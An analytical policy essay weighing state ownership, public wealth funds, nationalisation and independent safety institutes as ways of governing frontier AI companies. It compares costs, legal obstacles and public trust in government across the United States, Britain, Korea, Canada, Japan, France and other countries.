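Shareholdings give the state some influence inside a company. The Trump administration took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and it holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel with special veto rights. The Cato Institute (2026) counts more than 20 companies in which the administration has acquired stakes. In June 2026 Trump suggested that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public. On 2 July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed such a stake. Four days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House. In late October such schemes were still only ideas, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension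 Funds*.

A public fund could hold much larger stakes. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which contains the proposal that 69% of Americans supported in Verasight's poll. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The fund could not sell the shares or bail out the companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* adds that seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In June Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

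Defence production orders would let the government direct companies without owning them. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, allows a president to make companies fill government orders first for goods and services that national security requires. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 order to require companies to report large training runs. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposed using it to build publicly owned cloud computing. Early in 2026, during a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the act against the company.

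The Defense Production Act does not clearly allow a president to seize a company. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a 2025 newsletter by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, recounts that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952. A year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse.

Ackerman nevertheless called for full nationalisation of the AI industry on 30 October 2026, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). When readers mistook this for a bailout, Ackerman explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing.

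Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the state should step in only if investors abandon the companies. They would turn the research side into national laboratories and run the computing side like a water or electricity utility. Both plans exist only as opinion columns.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether the United States needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expected Washington to go ahead with one. Roughly on that schedule, AIP reported in November 2025 that members of the administration were comparing the Genesis Mission in scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. But the mission is about scientific discovery, and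 AGI development remains private. The government has mostly bought AI companies' products, for example through Pentagon contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

### The case for public ownership

Supporters argue that private companies have to put profit before safety. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic feared what corporations would do with AI, and then, in their view, gave in to the same market incentives. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman argues that if people who believe this keep building the technology, nobody should leave the decision to them.

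Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for stopping a release in advance does not make smaller harms legal. The better objection is that a company should not be the one to suggest the threshold.

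Governments have their own reasons to hurry AI development. The Genesis order describes the United States as being in "a race for global technology dominance", and in its dispute with Anthropic, the US government wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use the company's models. Public ownership would put safety first only if the government already did.

A second argument, made by Senator Sanders, is that the public deserves a share of AI companies' wealth because the companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that any public bailout should come with public ownership. Sanders's office estimates that paying out 5% of the $7 trillion fund each year would give each person more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of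 roughly 340 million Americans.

Paying the public $350 billion a year would be difficult. The fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, which companies pay to all shareholders alike. If the public's half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

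The payments could also undermine Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down, because every household would receive a cheque that grew with the companies' profits. A commissioner who voted to delay a profitable model might reduce everyone's payment just before an election.

The third argument is about control. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its ownership a question of sovereignty. Democracies do not let private citizens own nuclear weapons, however responsible they seem. Some industry leaders have had similar thoughts. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".

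A licensing law could also stop a dangerous release without state ownership. But a regulator depends on what companies disclose, while an owner with voting control could demand to see any model at any time. AISI's trouble getting Mythos 5.1 illustrates this difference. Access to information is therefore probably the best reason for ownership. The profit argument is weaker because taxes can also share out the gains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested taxing AI companies to support people who lose their jobs.

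### The case against

Adam Thierer argues against state ownership, including partial shareholdings, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper was published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

Thierer's main worry is political misuse. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. That may have been popular, but it shows how quickly a stake acquired for one purpose can serve another. Politicians with the same influence over AI companies could use it to change what the models tell people. Thierer points to Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. The commission could do that without owning any stations, so the example counts against discretionary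 power in general, not only ownership.

A second danger is that companies and officials become too close. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board that regulated American airlines, decided that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it. An AI company with the state as a shareholder might expect similar protection, because a government would hesitate to impose a rule that cut the value of its own shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a government stake partly as insurance against regulation.

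Thierer also expects AI to improve more slowly under state control, because officials would choose which ideas to fund and companies would spend their time pleasing them. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, the R Street Institute's reply to the Sanders bill, warns that the bill would give China the lead in AI. State programmes can move fast, as Apollo did, but Apollo had one clear goal, while AI companies are trying thousands of uses at once. Thierer's claim that markets adapt better to that kind of uncertainty is persuasive. But most American adults already think AI is developing too fast, and to them a delay would be a benefit, provided that other countries slowed down too.

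Ownership also faces a legal obstacle. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that taking half of a company's stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Sanders calls the measure a tax, and the courts would have to decide whether it is a tax or a taking. If they ruled it a taking, the public would have to pay up to $7 trillion for its half, about as much as the federal government spends in a year. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would face the same objection, which Ackerman suggests overcoming by adding judges to the Supreme Court if necessary.

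A low-trust public should find that suggestion alarming. The 1952 ruling protects AI companies from Trump, whom Ackerman opposes, as well as from a president Ackerman would support. If a court abandoned the ruling, companies would lose that protection under every later president.

Not all critics of state ownership are on the right. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers use AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that changing the owner would not alter that. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and a co-author agreed with Sanders in June that concentrated power was AI's most urgent risk, but rejected his stock fund. Some support for public stakes also crosses party lines. CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes Trump saying that he and Sanders "aren't that far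 apart" on economics.

### When people distrust both owners

Marquette's June poll found that Americans have little confidence in AI companies and not much more in the executive branch. It is reasonable to conclude that they should reject both as sole owners of a dangerous technology, but that leaves open what they should accept instead.

If voters who distrust both the state and AI companies reject public ownership and do nothing else, the companies keep control. Stopping everyone from building the most powerful models would require a ban, and only governments could inspect data centres and punish offenders. A ban therefore requires a good deal of trust in the state, perhaps more than a minority state shareholding would.

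Dividing control between a company and the government is the obvious compromise, but it can mean two very different things: either both must agree before anything happens, or each has its own AI system and can act alone. The table uses invented figures to show what each arrangement implies for a voter who thinks that a company in sole control of a dangerous model has a 40% chance of seriously misusing it over ten years, and that a government has a 30% chance.

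| Arrangement | Chance of serious misuse |
|---|---|
| Company alone | 40% |
| Government alone | 30% |
| Both must agree, and their mistakes are unrelated | 12% |
| Both must agree, but they tend to go wrong together | Up to 30% |
| Each has its own model and can act alone | 58% |

The 12% is the chance that both go wrong (40% of 30%). The 58% is the chance that at least one does, which is 100% minus the 42% chance (60% of 70%) that neither does.

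Requiring agreement never exposes this voter to more misuse than relying on the government alone, but it can block useful decisions. If each side would independently approve a good release 80% of the time, both would approve it only 64% of the time. That much delay would be irritating for a search engine but may be reasonable for a model that could help make a weapon.

Separate systems do worst in the table because it measures only misuse, but they protect well against a single owner deciding what everyone can read or how much it costs. Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* argues for a public system alongside the private ones because society should not rely solely on a small group of companies. Voters cannot judge from distrust alone whether the greater danger is censorship, which is a reason to want many owners, or AI-designed weapons, which are a reason to want a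 few owners who can each stop the others.

The Sanders bill comes close to requiring agreement, because an owner with exactly half the votes can block a resolution but cannot pass one alone. But it would also pay the public from the companies' profits, which gives both halves the same reason to approve a risky but lucrative model and moves the arrangement from the 12% row towards the 30% row. A 5% government stake has the same problem, since it would carry a financial interest but hardly any power to block decisions.

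Distrust of both owners therefore supports a public veto more than it supports public shares. The people who hold the veto should not profit from the company or depend on it, and preferably should not owe their jobs to a single politician. This does not require the state to own AI. The 69% in Verasight's poll may have wanted either the money or the veto, since the question did not separate them.

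### How much money it would take

Any plan for the state to take over frontier development has to account for how much the companies spend. In October 2026 Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These add up to as much as $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day.

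The table compares that with some public programmes. It adjusts Apollo's $25 billion and the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion for the rise in consumer prices since the mid-1960s and mid-1940s, so the results are approximate. The figure for federal research comes from Schneier and Sanders, and the figure for the Department of Energy's whole request comes from its *Budget in Brief*.

| Public spending | Amount today | Time the four companies take to spend it |
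|---|---|---|
| Apollo, whole programme | About $250 billion | 4 months |
| All federal research and development, one year | $200 billion | 14 weeks |
| Energy Department, 2027 request | $53.9 billion | 27 days |
| Manhattan Project, whole programme | About $35 billion | 17 days |
| Genesis Mission's office, 2027 request | $1.2 billion | 14 hours |
| AISI, one year before the October increase | About $80 million | 1 hour |
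| CAISSI, one year | $10 million | 7 minutes |

Officials who compare the Genesis Mission in scale to the Manhattan Project are exaggerating. The Manhattan Project took about four years and averaged nearly $9 billion a year in today's money, more than seven times the Genesis Mission's funding request.

NASA's budget peaked during the Apollo programme at just under $6 billion in 1966, about 0.7% of a much smaller American economy. A national AI effort on that scale would be affordable in principle, but the same share of today's economy would be some $230 billion a year, less than a third of what the four companies plan to spend.

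The comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect, because the companies' data centres also run email, shopping and millions of customers' AI queries. At $2 an hour per chip, renting 25,000 H100s for the 90-day training run in the earlier example would cost about $108 million, less than a tenth of the Genesis request. A government could easily pay for one such run. To keep up with the frontier, it would also need to pay for thousands of experiments, a new model every few months and researchers whom companies want to hire.

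That last cost is awkward for Schneier and Sanders's proposal to pay researchers on civil service scales and let the dissatisfied leave. They also observe that a frontier model loses its value within months. If so, a government that took over OpenAI would get a model that was soon out of date and might lose the people who could build the next one. It might still acquire data centres cheaply after a crash, but it would also take on the losses that caused the crash. Building and IT projects often go over budget, so the first estimate for a public replacement would probably be too low.

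### What Congress would have to approve

The five kinds of programme require very different things from a legislature. In the United States, Congress would face roughly these decisions:

- **Research computing:** a sum every year for supercomputers, electricity and staff. The Genesis order repeatedly makes its tasks conditional on available funds.
- **Shareholdings:** perhaps nothing after the purchase. The administration paid for its Intel stake with money that Congress had already provided for chip factories.
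- **A public fund:** one law to create it, and then a yearly vote on how to spend up to 5% of its value.
- **Defence production orders:** renewal of the act whenever it expires, and money for whatever the government orders.
- **Full nationalisation:** the whole operating budget every year, including chips, pay and power, plus compensation if the courts required it.

Government shareholdings are the easiest arrangement to keep out of yearly votes in Congress, so they are also the easiest to sustain and the hardest for Congress to supervise. A nationalised company would be the easiest to supervise but the hardest to sustain, because it would depend most on those votes. Giving it only as much as Meta plans to invest in 2026 would take nearly three times the Energy Department's entire budget request.

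The administration requested a much smaller sum for the Genesis Mission. For fiscal year 2027, it asked for $1.2 billion for the new office that runs the mission, mostly to build supercomputers and support partnerships with companies, and took the money from its request for the Department of Energy's Office of Science. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the House spending bill gave the new office nothing and the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the president requested, in effect reversing the transfer. The bill, which is before the U.S. Congress, covers only the year ending 30 September 2027, so the funding could be disputed again next year.

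Kuo (2026), in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, reports that the appropriations committee "strongly supports the goals" and that its Republican chairman, Tom Cole, praised the mission. But the committee told the department to use the money only for the purposes Congress had approved, barred it from moving funds around to start new projects, and complained that the committee needed basic information on time. The bill passed the committee by 34 votes to 25. The members distrusted the department's use of money and did not mention public opinion. The same narrower kind of distrust ended the Super Collider, and a nationalised AI company would have to ask the same committee for about a hundred times as much.

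## High-trust and low-trust countries compared

Most of the evidence so far comes from Britain and the United States, where few people trust the government. If public trust does much to sustain a state AI programme, high-trust countries should have better-funded laboratories or stronger laws. The OECD's 2025 survey allows a rough check because people in 33 countries answered the same question about trust in their national government.

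### Trust in 2025

According to the OECD, a majority trusts the national government in only eight of those countries. Trust is highest in Switzerland (62%), followed by Iceland (59%), Norway (57%), Luxembourg (55%) and Mexico (53%). The other three are Australia, Canada and Korea. The Mexican figure comes from in-person interviews with city residents only.

The last three are very close to half. Financial News' *Government of South Korea ranks 6th in OECD trust survey* (2026) gives 51.0% for Korea, 50.6% for Australia and 49.9% for Canada. Canada reaches 50% only after rounding, so it falls just short of the threshold used here for a high-trust democracy. With about 2,000 respondents in each country, random error alone could shift each figure by about two points, so their order means little.

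Japan, at 46%, falls between the high-trust and low-trust democracies. Germany is a low-trust democracy. The OECD (2024) found that 36% of Germans trusted their government in 2023, and the share moved by less than two points over the next two years, so it must have been between 34% and 38% in 2025. The share was 33% in Britain, 24% in Greece and 22% in France.

Greek trust fell eight points in two years while the economy was recovering. Unemployment dropped from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, and the government ran a budget surplus in 2024 and 2025, according to the Greek news site ot.gr. The OECD thinks trust lags behind performance in countries that have been through deep crises. If so, a low score can reflect government failures from ten years ago, which makes it a poor measure of state capacity today.

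The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the American civil service, put an identical question to Americans in spring 2026. Its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% expressed trust, which would rank the country 31st of 39, level with Latvia. This is firmer evidence than the Pew and Gallup figures that the United States is a low-trust democracy. If everyone who gave Marquette a more trusting answer would count as trusting on the OECD scale, the result suggests that only about one in seven of those who said they trusted Washington "only some of the time" would also count.

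The Partnership's figures have also fallen, from 40% in 2022 to 33% in 2025 and 27% in 2026, while Pew's were nearly flat from 2023 to 2025. So on one measure, American trust dropped during the period when CAISSI lost its directors and stopped publishing. The timing is weak evidence of a causal link, since no official gave public distrust as a reason, but it is enough not to rule one out.

Trust in the civil service matters as well as trust in the government. In France, 51% of people trust the national civil service and 22% trust the government, according to the OECD. In Greece, both figures are 24%. A laboratory staffed by civil servants might therefore start with much more goodwill in France than in Greece, although trust in the two governments is similar.

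### Eight democracies and their AI bodies

The table covers four countries at or near the top of the OECD's ranking and four with less trust. The American trust figure is from 2026 and the others are from 2025.

| Country | Trust | AI safety body, year founded | Yearly money | Legal basis | Power to compel companies | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 62% | None by the end of 2025 | – | – | – | – |
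| Norway | 57% | None by the end of 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Korea | 51% | Korea AI Safety Institute, 2024 | No comparable figure | AI Basic Act | None of its own | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Canada | 50% | Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2024 | About $7 million | Government decision | None | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Japan | 46% | Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024 | No comparable figure | Government decision | None | Testing guides and joint tests |
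| Britain | 33% | AISI, 2023 | About $80 million, before the October 2026 increase | Government decision | None | Continuing |
| United States | 27% | CAISSI, 2023 | $10 million | Government decision | None | Stopped by August 2026 |
| France | 22% | INESIA, 2025 | No comparable figure | Government decision | None of its own | Joint tests with other institutes |

No laboratory in the table can make a company hand over a model, whether the country is high-trust or low-trust. Only Korea's laboratory has a basis in legislation.

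The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, which lent it eight staff. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that it planned to expand to about 30, and that Kim said it was not a regulator and promised it would not hinder companies' expansion abroad. By September 2026 it had six people doing technical evaluations, against 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to the Korean business daily Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). Its budget and computing power were also well below those of Britain, the United States and Japan. The AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, is the institute's legal basis, but enforcement powers belong to the science ministry, which can investigate companies and fine them up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000).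 The act's special safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that threshold, according to Kaplan's account for Anthropic.

Edaily's comparison makes Britain and the United States look further ahead of Korea than they are. Its figure of 200 evaluators for Britain probably includes other staff, since Narayan counted "more than a hundred technical experts" at AISI a few weeks later. Korea's six evaluators amount to 0.12 per million people, slightly more than the 0.10 per million for the 34 in the United States. Even on Narayan's lower figure, Britain has about 12 times as many per person as Korea.

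Korea is spending far more on building models than on testing them. Its 2026 AI budget was 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion), nearly three times the previous year's (MLex, *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development*, 2025). A further 4.7 trillion won is to go into a state-backed frontier model meant to compete with the best Chinese open-source ones. The state will invest in return for equity, companies will have to match the money, and 3.9 trillion won of it will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). The frontier project comes to about $68 per resident. If the $10 million figure for America's CAISI is right, Korea spends less than 20 cents per resident on its own safety institute.

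The frontier project is closer to nationalised development than the Genesis Mission is, because the state would own part of the result. A high-trust democracy is therefore attempting the kind of programme that should need trust most, as the cost hypothesis would predict. But Korean governments steered industry long before they were trusted, and the project, which is due to start in March 2027, still depends on next year's budget. A separate state competition to build a national model is still running, with two finalists due in February. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that nobody is sure how the government will divide the work between the competition and the frontier project.

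**Canada.** The government announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that went mostly to computing power. The institute costs each Canadian about 17 US cents a year. It is part of the industry department and does some of its work through grants to academic researchers. Canada has done less well with legislation. A bill to regulate high-impact AI systems, before Parliament since 2022, died in January 2025 after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended the session. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation. The bill failed even though half of Canadians trust their government, but the cause was the suspension of Parliament, not a public backlash.

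**Japan.** Japan opened its institute in February 2024, three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs, and placed it in an agency that promotes information technology. The institute has written guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them to find weaknesses. Parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, but the law contains no penalties and depends on companies' cooperation. By September 2026 the institute had more money and computing power than Korea's, if Edaily is right, even though the OECD ranked Japan five places lower on trust. Japan's trust figure is doubtful because the question's wording has changed since 2021 and because Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025, in the middle of the survey season. New leaders often enjoy a few months of goodwill.

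**France.** In January 2025 France created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, by linking four existing bodies instead of founding a new organisation. They are the cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a team of digital specialists who advise regulators. Parliament had just voted out the previous government, so an institute that needed no new law was attractive. By 2026 France had gone through three governments since President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024. Confidence in the government's long-term decisions had fallen faster than most other measures of trust. The share of French people who think the government balances the interests of different generations fell from 37% in 2023 to 26% in 2025, and the share who expect it to use evidence fell from 43% to 37%. An AI safety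 programme needs public confidence on both points. But the European Commission holds the most powerful tools for enforcing AI rules in France, under the AI Act, so a weak French government matters less than it otherwise would.

Norway and Switzerland have the most trusting publics in the table, but neither had an AI safety institute by the end of 2025. Both spend public money on AI. The Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open language model called Apertus in September 2025. It was far from the frontier and was meant to give Swiss researchers and companies a model whose training data they could inspect.

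Distrust cannot explain why Norway has no laboratory. DFØ (2025), the Norwegian agency for public administration, found 57% trust in the government in a survey of about 16,000 residents, the same figure as the OECD's. The two may share data, so the match isn't independent confirmation. DFØ was more worried about falling trust in the public administration, which stood at 51%. Norwegians therefore trust the public administration less than the government, the reverse of the French pattern, and a laboratory run by officials would have slightly less public trust than the ministers who founded it.

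### Ranking trust against spending

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the countries in the table with more trust also tend to spend more per resident on testing AI. It uses only the order of the countries by trust and by spending. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

1. Rank the countries by trust, with Switzerland first and France eighth.
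2. Rank them by spending per resident. Britain is first at $1.15. Canada, at 17 cents, is ahead of the United States, at 3 cents. Norway and Switzerland spend nothing on such a laboratory, so they share seventh and eighth place, and each gets 7.5.
3. Place Korea, Japan and France, whose spending is uncertain. To give trust the benefit of the doubt, assume that every country apart from Britain, Norway and Switzerland spends exactly in order of trust.
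4. Subtract one rank from the other for each country, and square the difference.

| Country | Trust rank | Spending rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | 7.5 | 42.25 |
| Norway | 2 | 7.5 | 30.25 |
| Korea | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Japan | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Britain | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| United States | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| France | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | | | 108.5 |

5. Multiply the total by 6, divide by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of countries, and subtract the result from 1. That gives 1 − 651/504, or about −0.29.

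Even when the countries with uncertain rankings are placed to favour a positive link between trust and spending, higher trust goes with slightly less spending. The least favourable placement the known figures allow, with France second and Korea sixth, gives a correlation of about −0.8.

The correlation of −0.29 does not show that trust is bad for AI safety, because two unrelated rankings of eight countries would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about half the time. The correlation would have to be beyond roughly 0.74 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only the unfavourable arrangement reaches that threshold, and it requires France to outspend Canada per head through an institute with no organisation of its own.

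The result also depends on whether Norway and Switzerland, which have no laboratory, are included. Leaving them out because they never tried to set one up gives a result anywhere from 0.66 to −0.60, depending on where the uncertain countries are placed. Defensible choices can therefore produce either a positive or a negative result.

When governments formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, the founders included three of the OECD's eight majority-trust countries (Australia, Canada and Korea) and four of the other 26, counting the United States. This seems to suggest that higher-trust countries were more likely to join, but a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in five. The EU also joined as a single member, which gave its mostly lower-trust countries less reason to join separately.

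Comparing more countries would help, but there may never be enough. A researcher would need about 30 countries with comparable programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Most of the OECD's 38 members have no AI safety institute of their own.

### What else differs between these countries

Population size probably explains the Norwegian and Swiss zeros better than trust does. Testing a frontier model takes about the same staff and computing power in any country, so the cost per resident is higher in smaller countries. A laboratory with AISI's $80 million budget would cost Norwegians about $14 each, 12 times what it costs the British. Norway can also read AISI's published findings for free. A small country might reasonably leave the testing to larger ones even if its people trust their ministers, and it would be wrong to treat its low spending per head as a failure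 in that case.

Richer countries also tend to have more trust. Switzerland, Norway and Luxembourg are among the richest in the world, and their governments could afford a laboratory more easily than most. But Mexico, one of the poorest members of the OECD, has more trust than Canada and more than twice as much as France, a much richer country. The eight countries in the table are all fairly rich, so differences in income are unlikely to explain much of why some spend 3 cents and others a dollar.

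The location of AI companies may help explain why Britain and the United States diverged, and it matters elsewhere too. France, Canada and Korea each have ambitious AI companies well behind the frontier. These companies give their governments something to test and people to hire as testers. Korea's government will soon have an extra reason not to embarrass such a company, because it will own part of the one that builds the country's frontier model and also run the institute that ought to test it.

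A recent change of government may be the most awkward complication, since it can alter trust without altering the state's abilities. Korean trust rose by 14 points between the 2023 and 2025 surveys. In that time, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the National Assembly impeached him, and voters elected an opponent from the other main party in June 2025. The new government's interior minister, Yoon Ho-jung, credited its communication with the public, but trust would probably have rebounded after such a crisis under almost any successor. The OECD finds that trust varies more with people's political allegiance and whether they feel they have a say than with their income or age, so a new party in office can quickly change which citizens trust the government.

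A change of government does not always have this effect. Germany got a new chancellor in May 2025, but trust there barely moved. French trust fell as governments came and went. Trust can also rise without a change of government, as in Norway, where it was 48% in 2023 and rose by nine points under the same prime minister. Australia is the most encouraging case for a government that wants to earn trust slowly. The Australian Government's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* reports a rise from 38% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, much of it after Labor took office in 2022.

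Korea's place in the table depends heavily on the dates used. Its institute opened about a week before martial law, when the latest survey reading of trust was 37%. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, 12 days after impeaching the president. The act merged 19 separate bills, according to the OECD, so many legislators must have wanted some kind of law. Korea built the strongest legal basis of the eight as a low-trust democracy in a constitutional crisis. Trust was higher in the 2025 figures, so using them alone would make the law look like evidence for the benefits of trust.

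Trust later recovered, and the institute survived a change of the party in power, but in September 2026 its evaluation team was still smaller than the eight people who had opened it. Neither the high-trust nor the low-trust period produced a large laboratory. The new government spent its money on chips and models because those were its priorities.

### Trust in Singapore and China

Reported trust is higher still in some countries that are not full democracies. The communications firm Edelman (2026) gives China a score of 80 and Singapore 64 on its annual index, compared with 47 for the United States, 46 for Korea and 38 for Japan. The index averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations, so it doesn't measure trust in government alone. People in a one-party state may also be guarded with pollsters. More importantly, Chinese voters cannot remove a government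 that pays for an AI programme they dislike, and voters in Singapore have returned the same party to power at every election since 1959. High trust in these countries is therefore weak evidence of whether a democracy's programme would outlast the government that started it.

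## Ways to run a programme that need less public trust

A government that only 27% or 33% of people trust cannot wait for trust to rise before starting an AI safety programme, but it can design the programme so that fewer people have to rely on a minister's assurances. In the experiments on paying for public goods, people were more willing to pay a tax when the government could spend the money only on the stated purpose. Other designs use the same idea, and bodies in other fields have already tested most of them.

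### A founding statute

If parliament creates a laboratory by law, ministers need a public vote in parliament to abolish it or change its purpose. AISI and CAISSI have no such law.

Parliament created Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative science, in 2022 and barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years. But this protects the agency's existence more than its independence. In a 2026 letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to stay on after accepting a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what checks the government had made. Parliament had also left ARIA outside freedom of information law, so outsiders have fewer ways to look into such conflicts themselves.

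### Money set for several years

A budget that covers several years, or comes from outside the yearly vote, makes it harder for legislators to punish a body for an unwelcome report. AISI's funding from the 2025 Spending Review gives it some of this protection, though a later chancellor could reopen the settlement.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had better-protected funding. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a legal cap. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and ordered staff to stop most of their work. Congress cut the cap by nearly half that July. A secure budget is of little use if the director doesn't want to spend it, so a laboratory also needs some protection for its director.

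### A fixed term for the director

A director with a fixed term can publish bad news without risking dismissal if ministers need a good reason to end the term early. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the president can cut it short. On 1 August 2025 President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth and lowered its earlier estimates. He accused her of rigging the figures but offered no evidence.

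British law gives more protection to the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, because the chancellor cannot dismiss the chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. A similar rule would cost little and would suit AISI, whose findings might embarrass a government that had staked its reputation on AI.

### Whether independence protects a body

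Central banks have the longest record of legal independence. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth. However, voters who hate inflation may demand both an independent bank and low inflation, so the comparison cannot show that independence lowers inflation.

Thomas Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) instead studies a single central bank, using archives to count presidents' personal contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Drechsel estimated that pressure for lower interest rates, of the kind President Nixon applied, raised prices for years without a lasting gain in output. Nixon could apply this pressure in private conversations, without changing the law. CAISI's staff reportedly report informally to a White House office, and this could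 open a similar channel for political pressure.

Recent pressure on the Federal Reserve has been more public. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor whom the law lets a president remove only for cause, and the courts kept her in post while they considered the case. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the bank, and described the subpoenas as a response to its interest-rate decisions.

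Health officials had less protection and left office sooner. Peter Marks, the top vaccine official at the Food and Drug Administration, left under pressure in March 2025. In August the administration fired Susan Monarez, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), after less than a month in office. Monarez told senators that the health secretary had demanded that she approve vaccine recommendations in advance. KFF, a health research organisation, found that trust in the CDC for vaccine information fell from 57% in July to 50% in September.

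These cases suggest that legal protection can at least delay political interference. But investors also help protect the Federal Reserve, because they may sell government bonds within hours if they fear such interference. An AI laboratory doesn't have this second protection, so the same legal wording would probably protect it less.

American law may also offer less protection than it did. Garcia and Siegel Singh, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), expect recent Supreme Court rulings to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. One of those rulings, *Slaughter*, arose from Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

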